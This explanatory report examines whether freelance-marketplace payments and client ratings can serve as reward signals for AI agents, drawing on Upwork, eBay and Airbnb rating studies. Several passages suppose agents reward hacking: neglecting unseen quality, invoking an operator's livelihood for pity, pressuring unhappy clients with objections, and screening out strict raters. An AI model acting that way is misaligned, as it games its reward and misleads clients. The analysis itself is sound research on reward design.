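# Marketplace payments and client ratings as reward signals for AI agents

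## What a reward signal is, and what labor platforms record

Labor platforms are websites where people and firms hire strangers for single pieces of work, such as a logo, a translation or a small program. Upwork is the largest. The client commissions, pays for and rates the work, and a worker, or freelancer, does it. When a job ends, the platform records whether the client accepted the work, how much they paid and, often, what rating they left. This report calls these acceptances, payments and ratings marketplace signals.

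AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, have begun to take on the same kinds of work. A developer could train an agent to earn better payments and client ratings, or use these signals to choose between agents or test how good an agent is. These uses all assume that the signals track the true value of the work, which is what it is worth to the client once its effects are known, minus any harm to others.

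### How a number becomes behavior

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an AI system on a score. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that acts in an environment, observes the resulting state, receives rewards, and has to work out from this experience how to accumulate as much reward as possible. The reward is just a number. With a language model the procedure runs roughly like this. The model attempts a task many times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ. A person or a program scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, so that attempts with above-average scores become slightly more probable and the rest slightly less. In the simplest version, one attempt changes the parameters θ by

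Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log p(attempt)

Here R is the attempt's reward, b is the average reward on that task, α is a small step size, and the last term is the direction to move θ to make the attempt more probable. In an article on a training method meant to speed up learning, Microsoft describes agents that try again thousands of times before these small updates add up to a solution.

Training reflects what the client wants only as far as the reward R captures it. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents often work with delayed rewards and partial information. A job of two hundred steps may receive a single reward at the end, and a high reward then makes every step more probable, including the useless ones and any dishonest ones.

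R is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose an agent has an hour left to work on a pastry shop's website. Testing the checkout would raise the expected rating by only 0.05 stars, because few clients would notice the difference in the first week. A glossier front page and a warm delivery message would raise it by 0.3 stars. Attempts with the glossy page will score above average more often, and after enough updates the agent will stop testing checkouts. Reward hacking is raising the reward in ways that do not raise the true value. It requires no intent to deceive, because the update rule reinforces whatever scored well.

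The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Ratings might track quality closely among freelancers who mostly try to do decent work, but stop tracking it once an optimizer searches for every way to raise them other than doing better work.

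*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example from a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on future events. One participant, the monitor, had to report evidence relevant to how the contracts should settle. When the monitor earned money for new evidence, 0.80 contracts per simulated world settled wrongly. When it earned money per report, it flooded the record with repeats of old news, and the figure rose to 2.22. Errors increased in 34 of 40 worlds.

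### One job and the records it leaves

Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, explains the platform with the example of a pastry shop owner who knows how to bake but knows nothing about websites, and so posts a job. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, a benchmark that Upwork's researchers built from completed jobs on the platform, found that posts typically combine a short summary with file formats, quantities, deadlines and sometimes exact acceptance rules, such as a character limit for each item in a list. A post records what the client asks for, but that may not cover what the client needs. In Rabinovich's example, the owner has not thought about whether the shop needs a checkout page.

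Freelancers then send proposals with a price. Rabinovich said on The Brave Technologist's *How AI Agents Will Turn Freelancers Into Orchestrators With UpWork* that Uma, Upwork's AI assistant, drafts a project plan, searches for candidates, helps them write their proposals and then helps the client choose among them. After hiring someone for a fixed-price job, the client usually pays into escrow, where the platform holds the money until the client approves the work or a deadline passes. The platform can see much less once work begins because, as Rabinovich put it, "the work happens off the platform."

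After the freelancer delivers the work, the client can approve it, ask for changes, open a dispute or do nothing. Many platforms have an automatic release rule, which treats the client's silence as approval after a set number of days and pays the worker. The client can then leave a rating, and on many platforms the worker can rate the client too. The contract data that Yi and colleagues used summarize the deal fairly well but contain little about the work itself. The fields include start and end times, the job description, the amounts for the job and its milestones, the category and the level of expertise.

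An acceptance shows that the client reviewed the work, or had the chance to, and released the payment. But it is recorded before some defects appear. On the Leveraging AI podcast episode *How to build business strategy for the AI era*, Rabinovich imagined a client who calls the new site wonderful, uses it for three days and then finds that the domain has expired. By then the client has already accepted the work. A security hole could take a year to surface, and the owner might never trace the damage back to the job.

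The client and freelancer agree on the payment for a fixed-price job before the work begins. The amount reflects what the client expected to get and how well the freelancer bargained, and superb work earns the same as work that barely passes. Hourly contracts pay more for the same job if the freelancer works slowly. Yi and colleagues left hourly jobs out of their benchmark because the scope and the quality of the outcome were too ambiguous.

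Ratings have finer grades and can reflect communication, punctuality and taste. But they are still impressions, and clients can only rate what they can see. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment called Project Deal, in which AI models traded goods on people's behalf. The Claude model Haiku sold a bike for $38 and the stronger Opus sold the same bike for $65, yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. A seller who gets $38 doesn't know that another model could have got $65. Many freelance clients are in the same position because they hired someone for work they could not do or judge themselves.

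People outside the contract do not appear in these records. One of the postings that Yi and colleagues mention asked for German-language reviews of dating sites. If the reviewer has never used the sites, the reviews mislead readers, but the client may still give five stars. The records also omit work that an agent declined. An agent that refuses to write fake reviews gets no acceptance, payment or rating, so training on marketplace signals would not reward the refusal but would reward an agent that accepted the job. An agent could also raise its average rating by taking only easy jobs and clients who seem likely to be satisfied. Historical data sets can leave out even more. UpBench, for example, starts from jobs that freelancers completed and clients paid for, which excludes abandoned and refused jobs.

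### How sound a signal has to be

A marketplace signal is sound if optimizing an agent to raise it also raises the true value. Past correlation between the two does not establish this, because correlations tend to break down once a measure becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Early in training, the easiest way for an agent to improve its rating is probably to do honest work, such as finishing the job and following the brief. Once those gains run out, the agent may find other ways to raise the rating, which can keep climbing while the true value stalls or falls. A signal might therefore be sound for a short training run but not a long one, or for a weak agent but not a capable one with more ways to influence the client. How sound the signal needs to be depends on what the developer uses it for.

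Training an agent on the signal alone is the most demanding use of it. Over thousands of updates, the agent can learn to exploit any gap between the signal and the true value, and no other reward discourages it from doing so.

A reward signal can be easier to game and still be useful if it is one of several. Suppose the total reward adds a client's rating to the results of automated tests and a security scan. A trick then raises the total only if it gains more on the rating than it loses on the tests and the scan. Combining rewards helps to the extent that they miss different problems. Adding up a client's acceptance, payment and rating would help much less than it seems to, because all three usually come from one person who looked at the same deliverable at about the same time.

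A client or platform that uses signals to choose between finished agents needs them to rank the agents correctly. A half-star rise in every agent's ratings leaves the ranking unchanged, but giving one agent the easygoing clients distorts it. Among ten equally good agents with short records, the top-ranked one is just the luckiest. Whether earnings identify the better agent also depends on the payment rule. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, when the market paid for new evidence, traders whose agent was Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 more units of simulated profit per episode than traders with the weaker Haiku. When it paid per report, the gap was 2.9 units, with an uncertainty of 3.9, so earnings hardly separated the two agents. That comparison covers only six simulated worlds. Choosing between agents also creates some optimization pressure, since developers will build agents for whatever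 the ranking favors.

Evaluation means measuring how good an agent is without training or selecting on the result. It puts the least pressure on the signal, and random errors average out over enough jobs, but the signal's overall level must be accurate. A uniform half-star drift makes the signal useless for evaluation. The same signal can still be good enough to train on for a while, because the drift cancels out of the training formula above, where b rises along with R.

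### The case for marketplace signals

Jobs on a labor platform are tasks that someone needed done, whereas researchers who invent training tasks have to guess what people need. Clients also lose money if they approve bad work. A client who releases $300 for a broken website loses $300, while an annotator who marks a bad answer as good loses nothing. This should make careless approval rarer and fake approval more expensive. Clients make these judgments anyway, so collecting them adds little cost. There are also many of them, as VentureBeat put Upwork at roughly 800,000 active clients and more than 3 million jobs a year.

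David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have argued that agents should learn from measurable consequences in the world. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) lists costs, error rates, profit and sales among the possible measures. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton also warned that an agent will quickly outgrow any static procedure for producing synthetic training data as it gets stronger. A marketplace is a plausible solution to this problem because clients bring new jobs every day.

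Rabinovich also told VentureBeat that bad things would happen if self-driving cars explored new routes to the airport by ignoring traffic signs, whereas a wrong website "doesn't cost very much, and there's no negative side effects." The claim about cost is mostly true for small jobs. The jobs in Upwork's benchmark of agents cost less than $500 each and belong to a segment worth under 6% of the platform's services volume. The claim about side effects is too strong. If a web shop leaks its customers' card numbers, the damage could exceed the price of building the shop, and it would fall on people who never agreed to take part in an agent's training.

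### Upwork's "reinforcement learning from experience"

Rabinovich is the most prominent advocate of the idea. Upwork's custom approach is called RLEF, for "reinforcement learning from experience," in the notes to his interview with The Data Exchange, *Why Digital Work is the Perfect Training Ground for AI Agents* (2025). He explained the idea most fully on Leveraging AI, without using the acronym. He argued that the rules of a board game supply the reward, but most human work has no such rules, so reinforcement learning breaks down without a source of rewards. On Upwork, he said, agents could try many solutions, including ones no human would have thought of, and human experts would only have to check whether a solution is correct. He compared this to hard problems in complexity theory, where checking an answer takes far less effort than finding one.

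In this description the reward comes from an expert's verdict, not from client payments or star ratings. RLEF, as far as he has explained it, is therefore related to training on marketplace signals but may be something different. An expert and a client can disagree about the same work. Yi and colleagues caution that their experts' checklists do not fully capture taste, polish or communication, all of which can decide whether a client accepts the work. Rabinovich also said that the feedback would arrive while the agent is working, rather than as labels that people prepare for training, so it is unclear whether a verdict changes the agent's parameters or only guides its next attempt.

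The comparison with complexity theory looks weak too. It holds for problems where a quick check can fully verify the answer, as with a filled-in sudoku. But in People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, Rabinovich himself estimated that more than 90% of the work on Upwork is qualitative, and he called validating such work a largely unsolved problem.

As of early December 2026, Upwork does not appear to have published a description of the RLEF method or results from any agent trained with it. Yi and colleagues stored their experts' feedback so that later research could train on it, but did no training themselves. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, called the platform an "amazing training ground" for agent developers in an interview, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), but gave no results. Academic work has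 mostly used simulations. *Diagon* (2026) is a test market in which AI agents bid for one another's work and build payment and reputation histories. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), agents in a mock freelance market receive a prompt to maximize their earnings. The closest commercial example is probably Cursor's coding agent, which its maker trained on live users' reactions.

*The Market Is the Reward*, which appeared in November 2026, is about financial and prediction markets. It mentions labor platforms only to note that generative AI has made written job applications less informative, and it offers no evidence on ratings or acceptances as rewards for freelance work. Its central argument still applies to labor platforms. When an agent learns in a market, the market's payment rule is the reward, and Chen and colleagues want designers to choose that rule deliberately. On a labor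 platform the rule includes automatic release, so an agent trained on payments would earn the same reward from a client who never opened the file as from one who checked the work and was pleased.

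## How ratings rose over a decade on one freelance platform

On one large freelance platform, clients' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. In *Reputation Inflation* (2020, later published in *Marketing Science* in 2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden used the platform's records to work out how much of the rise came from happier clients and how much from lower standards. The part that came from lower standards is rating inflation. Because it comes from the raters, it could distort an agent's reward even if the agent did nothing to game its scores.

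### What clients scored

When a contract ended, the client scored the worker from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Skills and quality of work counted for 20% each. Availability, adherence to schedule, communication and cooperation counted for 15% each, so conduct made up 60% of the total. A worker with 3s for skills and quality and 5s for everything else would get 4.2 stars. AI agents are always available and rarely miss a deadline, which would give them an advantage on this scale whatever the quality of their work.

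The platform then averaged a worker's scores across jobs, weighting each job by its dollar value. For example, five stars on a $2,000 job and one star on a $100 job average 4.81. Profiles showed a lifetime average and, more prominently, an average for the last six months. Client and worker had 14 days to rate each other, and neither saw the other's rating until both had rated or the time was up, so neither could retaliate for a bad rating with one of their own. About 82% of eligible clients left a rating.

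Almost half of the rise, 0.53 stars, came in 2007. Filippas and colleagues found the same upward trend among clients hiring for the first time, workers on their first job, jobs under $100, jobs over $1,000 and the two most common types of task, so a change in who used the platform, or for what, probably doesn't explain the rise. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they could get data for: a competing labor platform, a home-sharing site, a rental market for a durable good and a market for local services.

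### Separating inflation from satisfaction

Work on the platform may really have improved, for instance because search got better or weak workers left. To separate the two causes, Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of the same client's satisfaction that had less reason to inflate. They used an early period to learn which star rating went with each value of that measure, and then applied the early exchange rate to later jobs:

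inflation ≈ average of [s − ŝ(a)]

Here s is the public score on a later job, a is the second measure for the same job, and ŝ(a) is the score that a client with the same a would have given in the early period. If scores rise only because clients are happier, s and ŝ(a) rise together and their difference stays near zero.

The written review was one such measure. The researchers trained a model to predict the stars from the words and short phrases in early reviews, then applied it unchanged to later ones. Actual scores rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the scores predicted from the text rose only to 4.25. The gap of 0.61 stars is about 68% of the total rise of 0.90. With a model trained on a larger set of reviews from later quarters, the share was 57%. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), estimated 35–45%, so the figure depends a good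 deal on the modeling.

The researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds because written praise can inflate too. One client described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development." But the estimates could also be too high, because text is a noisy measure of satisfaction, and a model trained on noisy data makes predictions that fall too close to the average of its training period. If clients had become much happier by 2016, the frozen model would have captured only part of the improvement, and the rest would have looked like inflation. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the text tracks satisfaction one to one.

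Two other comparisons are harder to dismiss. The researchers compared the star ratings that accompanied identical sentences in 2008 and 2015. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The other comparison used private ratings. For a time the platform also asked clients whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to the worker or to other clients. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not," while fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public. Among those who answered "definitely not," 28.4% publicly gave 4 stars or more, and 15.7% gave more than 4.75. Almost nobody praised a worker in private while giving a bad public score. In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell, while the average public score for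 the same contracts rose slightly.

A 4-star rating can therefore come from a client who would never use the agent again, and a developer who trains on ratings would count it as a mild success.

### Why clients give scores they don't believe

The paper's model has strong and weak workers, and a score that is either good or bad. Clients see a worker's latest score and pay what they expect the work to be worth, so a bad score lowers the worker's next payment by some amount Δw. A client who received bad work gets a benefit h from telling the truth, but also bears a fraction c of the worker's loss. The client gives a good score anyway if

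h ≤ c · Δw

The fraction c is the share of the worker's loss that the client feels, through things such as guilt, angry messages, a refusal to help with later problems, or other workers' reluctance to take jobs from a harsh rater. Suppose a bad score would cost the worker $100 in future pay and the client feels a tenth of that, or $10. If telling the truth is worth only $5 to the client, the client will give a good score.

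The loss Δw depends in turn on how honest other clients are. If p is the share of clients who report bad work truthfully, m the share of strong workers, q_H and q_L the chances that strong and weak workers do a job well, and k the share of all jobs that go badly, then

Δw(p) = m(1 − m)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − p·k²)

If half the workers are strong and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 20% of the time, k is 0.5. Δw is then 0.36 of the value of a good job if every client is honest, and 0.18 if none are.

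In the basic model, the penalty for a bad score shrinks as lying spreads, because a good score is worth little when nearly everyone gets one. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that Filippas and colleagues put first. They suggest that as scores rise, two stars becomes more damaging to a worker and harder for a client to give, so clients inflate further. The basic model can explain why scores rise quickly from an honest start and then level off, as they did on the platform, but it doesn't produce this spiral.

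An appendix gets closer by also assuming that weak workers sometimes produce a disaster, and that clients always report disasters truthfully. As clients stop reporting ordinary disappointments, a bad score increasingly means a disaster. If a tenth of weak workers' jobs are disasters, and the other numbers stay as above, the chance that a badly rated worker is strong falls from 20% when all clients are honest to 14% when only a fifth of clients with ordinary disappointments report them honestly. The badly rated worker's pay falls too. Even then, the pay gap between well-rated and badly rated workers need not widen, because good scores also lose value. The claim that clients face a rising cost is plausible, but the paper's mathematics supports it only in part.

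### What happened when private scores became public

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would show an average of the private scores on each worker's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores came in, so that workers could not tell which client had given which score. This created a natural experiment, in which private scores should have stayed the same if clients inflated their ratings only because they feared the worker's reaction, and risen if clients also wanted to avoid harming the worker's prospects.

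The scores went up almost immediately, while the sentiment of the written reviews barely changed. Across roughly 900,000 contracts, the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the text widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. In an analysis that compared each client with their own earlier behavior and allowed for a trend, the gap jumped by 0.07 points and then grew by about 0.01 points a month. The effect is small, about 8% of the gap's usual spread. But Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that, at that pace, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

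Filippas and colleagues conclude that much of the pressure is guilt. The test can't fully establish that, because the platform made the change for everyone at once and the researchers had to use the text predictions in place of a control group. They also mention that workers may have started asking clients for high private scores once those scores counted. In that case the pressure came from the workers' behavior, and guilt may have had less to do with it.

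### If the rated party were an AI agent

The difference between those two explanations matters a lot for agents. The model predicts strong inflation where people rate other people and much less where they rate products such as films, because a film does not suffer from a bad review. If clients come to see an agent as a product, pity should fade and the private and public scores should move closer together. But some pity may remain, because a freelancer or a small firm might run the agent, and an agent trained on ratings could learn to raise its scores by mentioning its operator's livelihood.

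Clients could easily still fear a dispute when the worker is an AI agent. The 2019 version reports a survey by the platform in which 20% of clients said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive rating. A human worker has limited time to argue with an unhappy client, but an agent could send every such client a long, polite and well-documented objection with almost no effort. If some clients then gave five stars just to end the conversation, training on those ratings would reinforce the objections.

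Clients might worry even more about a reputation for harshness if they were hiring AI agents. Workers on this platform could look up the ratings a client had given to earlier workers. Few people would check these carefully before every job, but an agent could do it in seconds and decline clients who rate strictly. Clients who wanted to hire the best agents would then have a reason to rate generously.

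Habit also raises ratings. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a later study of reviewers on an online platform, found that newcomers were less likely to inflate their ratings than people who had absorbed the community's norms. Clients who have learned that five stars means "no complaints" would probably rate an agent on the same scale.

My guess would be the wrong basis for a forecast here, since the platform data end in 2016 and concern human workers.

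A client can feel pity without the worker causing it, but disputes and efforts to screen out strict clients depend on the rated party's behavior, which training can change in an agent. Under the model, agents' ratings might therefore inflate more slowly than human workers' at first, then faster once agents learn which pressures work.

A developer could collect private ratings and use them only for training. The platform's experience suggests that clients are more candid when a score has no public consequences. Private ratings would remove the fear of looking harsh, but an agent that talks to the client before the rating could still ask for a high one.

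### How many ratings it takes to tell two agents apart

Inflation also squeezes scores against the top of the scale, and subtracting the average drift can't undo that. Suppose 85% of one agent's ratings are perfect and 83% of another's are. A buyer wants at most a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The standard formula for the number of ratings per agent is

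n = (1.960 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.960 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that match those two requirements. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.83,

n = 7.85 · (0.1275 + 0.1411) / 0.0004 ≈ 5,270

or about 5,300 ratings for each agent. This assumes that both agents get similar clients and jobs, which a marketplace doesn't guarantee.

Rating inflation accounts for part of that number. If half of all unhappy clients give a perfect score anyway, the two agents satisfy 70% and 66% of their clients. With honest ratings, the same formula gives about 2,130 ratings for each agent.

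In the Upwork data from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), the average worker had 2.17 contracts a quarter. At that pace, a human worker would need about 600 years to collect 5,270 ratings. An agent that finished 200 jobs a day could collect them in a month, but its developer might update it in that time, and its average rating would then mix ratings of different versions.

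Large differences show up after far fewer ratings. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) found in *Learning from Online Ratings* that 25 transactions on eBay are enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood, even though the ratings are biased. By the formula above, about 25 ratings each would also separate an agent with 85% perfect scores from one with 50%. Inflated ratings can still screen out bad agents, but they are much less useful for choosing between good ones, which is the choice a client faces once the bad ones are gone.

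Scores on the freelance platform also came to depend less on who did the work. Filippas and colleagues estimated that the share of variation in scores not explained by the worker's identity rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016. They assumed that workers' true quality varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If weak workers left and the rest became more alike, some of the increase reflects a real change in the workforce.

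Platforms may have little incentive to correct inflated ratings. *Inflation of online ratings can be beneficial and detrimental* (2022), a summary of research by Arslan Aziz and colleagues on restaurants in one city, reports that rating inflation raised sales but made ratings less informative and users less willing to try new places. A similar reluctance among clients would make it harder for a new and better agent to get its first jobs.

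The ceiling also affects training, because the update rule from the previous section weights each attempt by R − b, its reward minus the average. With an average of 4.85, a perfect score contributes only +0.15 and a one-star score −3.85, so a single one-star score outweighs 25 perfect ones. The agent would learn mostly from the few clients who are still willing to give a low score, and they may not want the same things as other clients.

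### Whether clients still hire on ratings

Even an accurate rating affects the market only if clients act on it. Siddiq and Zhang studied 49,610 Upwork workers with 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts a worker would get each quarter: the worker's self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate. They measured the importance of each kind by adding it to every combination of the others and averaging how much the prediction changed. They then compared results from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, for types of work that AI can speed up to different degrees.

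In translation, the most exposed type of work, the contribution of reputation fell by 2.9% relative to work with no exposure. The combined contribution of the three blocks that signal skill fell by 7.8%, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the skill blocks fell by 10.1% and price rose by 1.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence about star ratings than they appear, because the reputation block also includes badges, written feedback and past job titles. The four blocks also add up to predicted demand, which fell by about 7% in the most exposed work, so their total had to fall. The rise in price is more informative because it happened despite that decline. In the last four quarters, demand in exposed work also moved toward cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as a sign that clients expect AI to even out the quality of different workers' output,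 and so see less reason to pay for a strong record.

If they are right, the model of Filippas and colleagues implies that clients could rate somewhat more honestly as ratings lose influence over hiring, because it is easier to give a bad score that costs the worker less future income. An agent trained on its earnings in such a market would have less to gain from protecting its ratings and more from undercutting competitors on price.

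## Retaliation and silence in eBay and Airbnb reviews

A client who received poor work and doesn't want to give a false score can choose not to rate it. About 18% of clients on the freelance platform left no rating. In one sample of eBay sales from 2002, about a third of buyers left none. Some had a good reason not to, because a seller who got a bad rating could retaliate by giving the buyer one.

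At the time, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale. eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second had already seen the other's rating. A trader's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, including those received as a buyer and as a seller. Many people both bought and sold, so a buyer who complained risked a negative rating in return that would later put off their own customers.

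### How sellers answered complaints

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels advised eBay on changing its rating system, and in *Engineering Trust* (2012) they examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Shared unhappiness with bad transactions wouldn't by itself make the order matter so much. Sellers who gave a negative rating also did so sooner if the buyer had given one, after a median of 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days if the buyer's rating was positive.

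The clearest evidence of retaliation comes from 2007, when eBay added anonymous "detailed seller ratings" from 1 to 5 for things like communication and shipping time. Sellers saw only the averages. Sellers gave a negative rating in return to 0.4% of buyers who left the lowest detailed ratings but a positive open rating, and to 46.8% of those whose open rating was also negative. If a negative rating costs a buyer $20 in future business, the expected cost of complaining is $9.36 in an open rating and 8 cents in a hidden one. Some of the gap in retaliation rates may exist because buyers who had already quarreled with the seller were probably more likely to complain openly.

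Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides rated. It was rare partly because buyers who feared it kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. A platform that only counted retaliatory ratings would therefore underestimate how much the threat of retaliation affects ratings.

Sellers had another reason to retaliate. eBay removed ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them, so a seller could give a buyer a negative rating and then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) tested this rule in laboratory markets. The rule was meant to encourage traders to make up for bad transactions, but it led them to distort their ratings strategically and made them less trusting and less trustworthy. The marketplaces that prompted this research have since dropped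 the rule.

### What silent buyers thought

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) tried to estimate how satisfied buyers were when they left no rating. They used data from 51,062 rare coin auctions on eBay between April and September 2002. Buyers rated 68% of these sales, and 99% of their ratings were positive.

The model assumes that each trader has a good, mediocre or bad experience, and then either reports it truthfully or stays silent. Dellarocas and Wood sorted the auctions into 25 patterns by what each side did and who rated first. They then looked for the mix of experiences and reporting habits that best explained how common the patterns were and when the ratings arrived. The timing helps because traders usually recognize a good transaction sooner than a bad one. These are the estimates for buyers:

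| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of rating if the seller hasn't rated | Change in the daily rate of rating after a positive rating from the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% | × 3.28 |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% | × 0.37 |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% | × 2.53 |

The silence came mostly from mildly dissatisfied buyers. Very dissatisfied buyers usually complained, although that estimate is rough, ranging from about 52% to 97%. A seller could rate only once, so a buyer who had already received a positive rating could complain safely. The last column shows that very dissatisfied buyers complained more readily in this case, which supports the idea that fear had held some of them back. Mildly dissatisfied buyers seem to have stayed silent in return for the positive rating.

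The assumption that traders either tell the truth or stay silent isn't quite right. In the 2007 data, 15% of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1 still left a positive open rating, as did 30% of those whose ratings averaged 2. This probably has little effect on the estimates, because such low averages made up less than 2% of the total. The assumption also excludes sellers who have no complaint about the buyer but leave a negative rating in revenge.

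A bigger problem is that the model has no category for buyers who never rate anyone. If the seller gives a positive rating right after the sale, the estimates imply that a satisfied buyer will eventually rate with probability

1 − (1 − 0.677)^3.279 ≈ 0.975

The model therefore counts almost every buyer who stays silent after early praise from the seller as dissatisfied. About 34% of buyers whose seller had praised them first never left a rating. Some of them may have been happy but not bothered to rate, in which case the 20.4% figure is too high.

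A simpler calculation uses only the share of auctions that buyers rated positively, 67.1%, and the share they left unrated, 32.2%. If the ratings were honest, between 67.1% and 99.3% of buyers were satisfied, depending on how many of the silent ones were. eBay's users couldn't calculate even this wide range for a trader, because the site didn't publish how many of the trader's sales had gone unrated. Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay publish that number.

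### How silence changes the score

Non-response bias is the distortion that arises when satisfied and dissatisfied clients leave ratings at different rates. Let s be the share of satisfied clients, r₊ the chance that a satisfied client rates and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied client does. If everyone who rates is honest, the share of positive ratings is

P = s · r₊ / [s · r₊ + (1 − s) · r₋]

Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and satisfies 80% of its clients. If 60% of the 800 satisfied clients rate, they leave 480 positive ratings. If 5% of the 200 dissatisfied clients rate, they leave 10 negative ones. The agent's score is 480 out of 490, or 98%. These numbers are close to the eBay estimates, which also imply that only about 5% of all dissatisfied buyers would rate before the seller did.

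The same formula in terms of odds separates the quality of the work from the decision to rate:

P / (1 − P) = [s / (1 − s)] · [r₊ / r₋]

Here the true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1, but satisfied clients are 12 times as likely as dissatisfied ones to leave a rating, so the odds that a rating comes from a satisfied client are 48 to 1. If the factor of 12 were the same for every agent, it wouldn't change their ranking, and a developer who knew it could divide it out. But the factor differs between sellers when only some of them scare off complaints. An agent can therefore raise its odds in the ratings by discouraging complaints, without doing better work.

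### Attempts to make complaints safer

In 2005, RentACoder, a marketplace where clients hired programmers, switched to simultaneous reveal, which hid both ratings until both sides had rated or a deadline had passed. Bolton and colleagues compared ratings before and after the switch in a data set of 192,392 transactions. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so clients and programmers were reacting less to each other's ratings. Average ratings didn't change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings than before.

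Bolton and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good, and the seller then chose its quality q, from 0 to 1. The seller earned p − 100q and the winning buyer earned q·v − p, where p is the price and v is what a perfect version was worth to that buyer. Buyers always paid, so sellers never had a legitimate reason to complain. One group used open ratings like eBay's, a second used simultaneous reveal, and a third used open ratings plus an extra rating of the seller that the seller couldn't respond to.

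Both changes made buyers rate goods of middling quality more harshly but barely affected ratings of perfect and very poor goods. Ratings also predicted quality better. With open ratings, a seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering at least 90% quality, compared with about 80% under either alternative. The extra rating raised the total value of trade by 27%. Simultaneous reveal raised it by 16%, which could be chance, and cut the share of buyers who rated from about 80% to 68%.

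The finding about middling goods matters for training because an agent that already avoids disasters has mostly mediocre work left to improve, and open ratings hide mediocre work.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested simultaneous reveal in a large randomized experiment on Airbnb. Guests and hosts in the control group could read a review as soon as the other side submitted it, while those in the treatment group could read it only after both had submitted reviews. The treatment group wrote more reviews, partly out of curiosity about what the other side had written. They also retaliated less and returned praise less often, which lowered ratings slightly.

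The small effect suggests that fear of retaliation wasn't the main reason for high ratings on Airbnb. The freelance platform in the previous section already used simultaneous reveal, and its average rating still rose to 4.85. Clients may also want to avoid harming the person they rate, and temporarily hiding the ratings doesn't change that.

eBay went further in May 2008 and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, measured the effect with the detailed seller ratings. Sellers couldn't trace these to a particular buyer either before or after the change, so a rise in them should reflect better service. They did rise significantly, and sellers were no more likely to leave the site. Klein and colleagues conclude that sellers responded by behaving better. Those with poor ratings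 before the change tended to improve, though they still rated below the others.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan studied the same change in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* and attributed 49–77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share. The two results are partly compatible, because a bad seller can lose sales without leaving the site. For AI agents, sellers improving their behavior resembles training, while bad sellers losing business resembles selection, where clients move to a better agent. More candid complaints seem to have helped with both on eBay, but eBay made other changes in 2008, so the ban may not explain all of the improvement.

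### Counting ratings over all transactions

Even after the ban, far more buyers complained to eBay than left negative ratings. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including the unrated ones. In the notation above, the new score is

E = s · r₊

The term r₋ no longer appears, so a seller gains nothing by persuading an unhappy buyer to stay silent. The agent with 480 positive ratings from 1,000 jobs now scores 48%, and one that satisfies only half its clients scores 30%. Under the usual score, the two would be much closer, at 98% and 92%.

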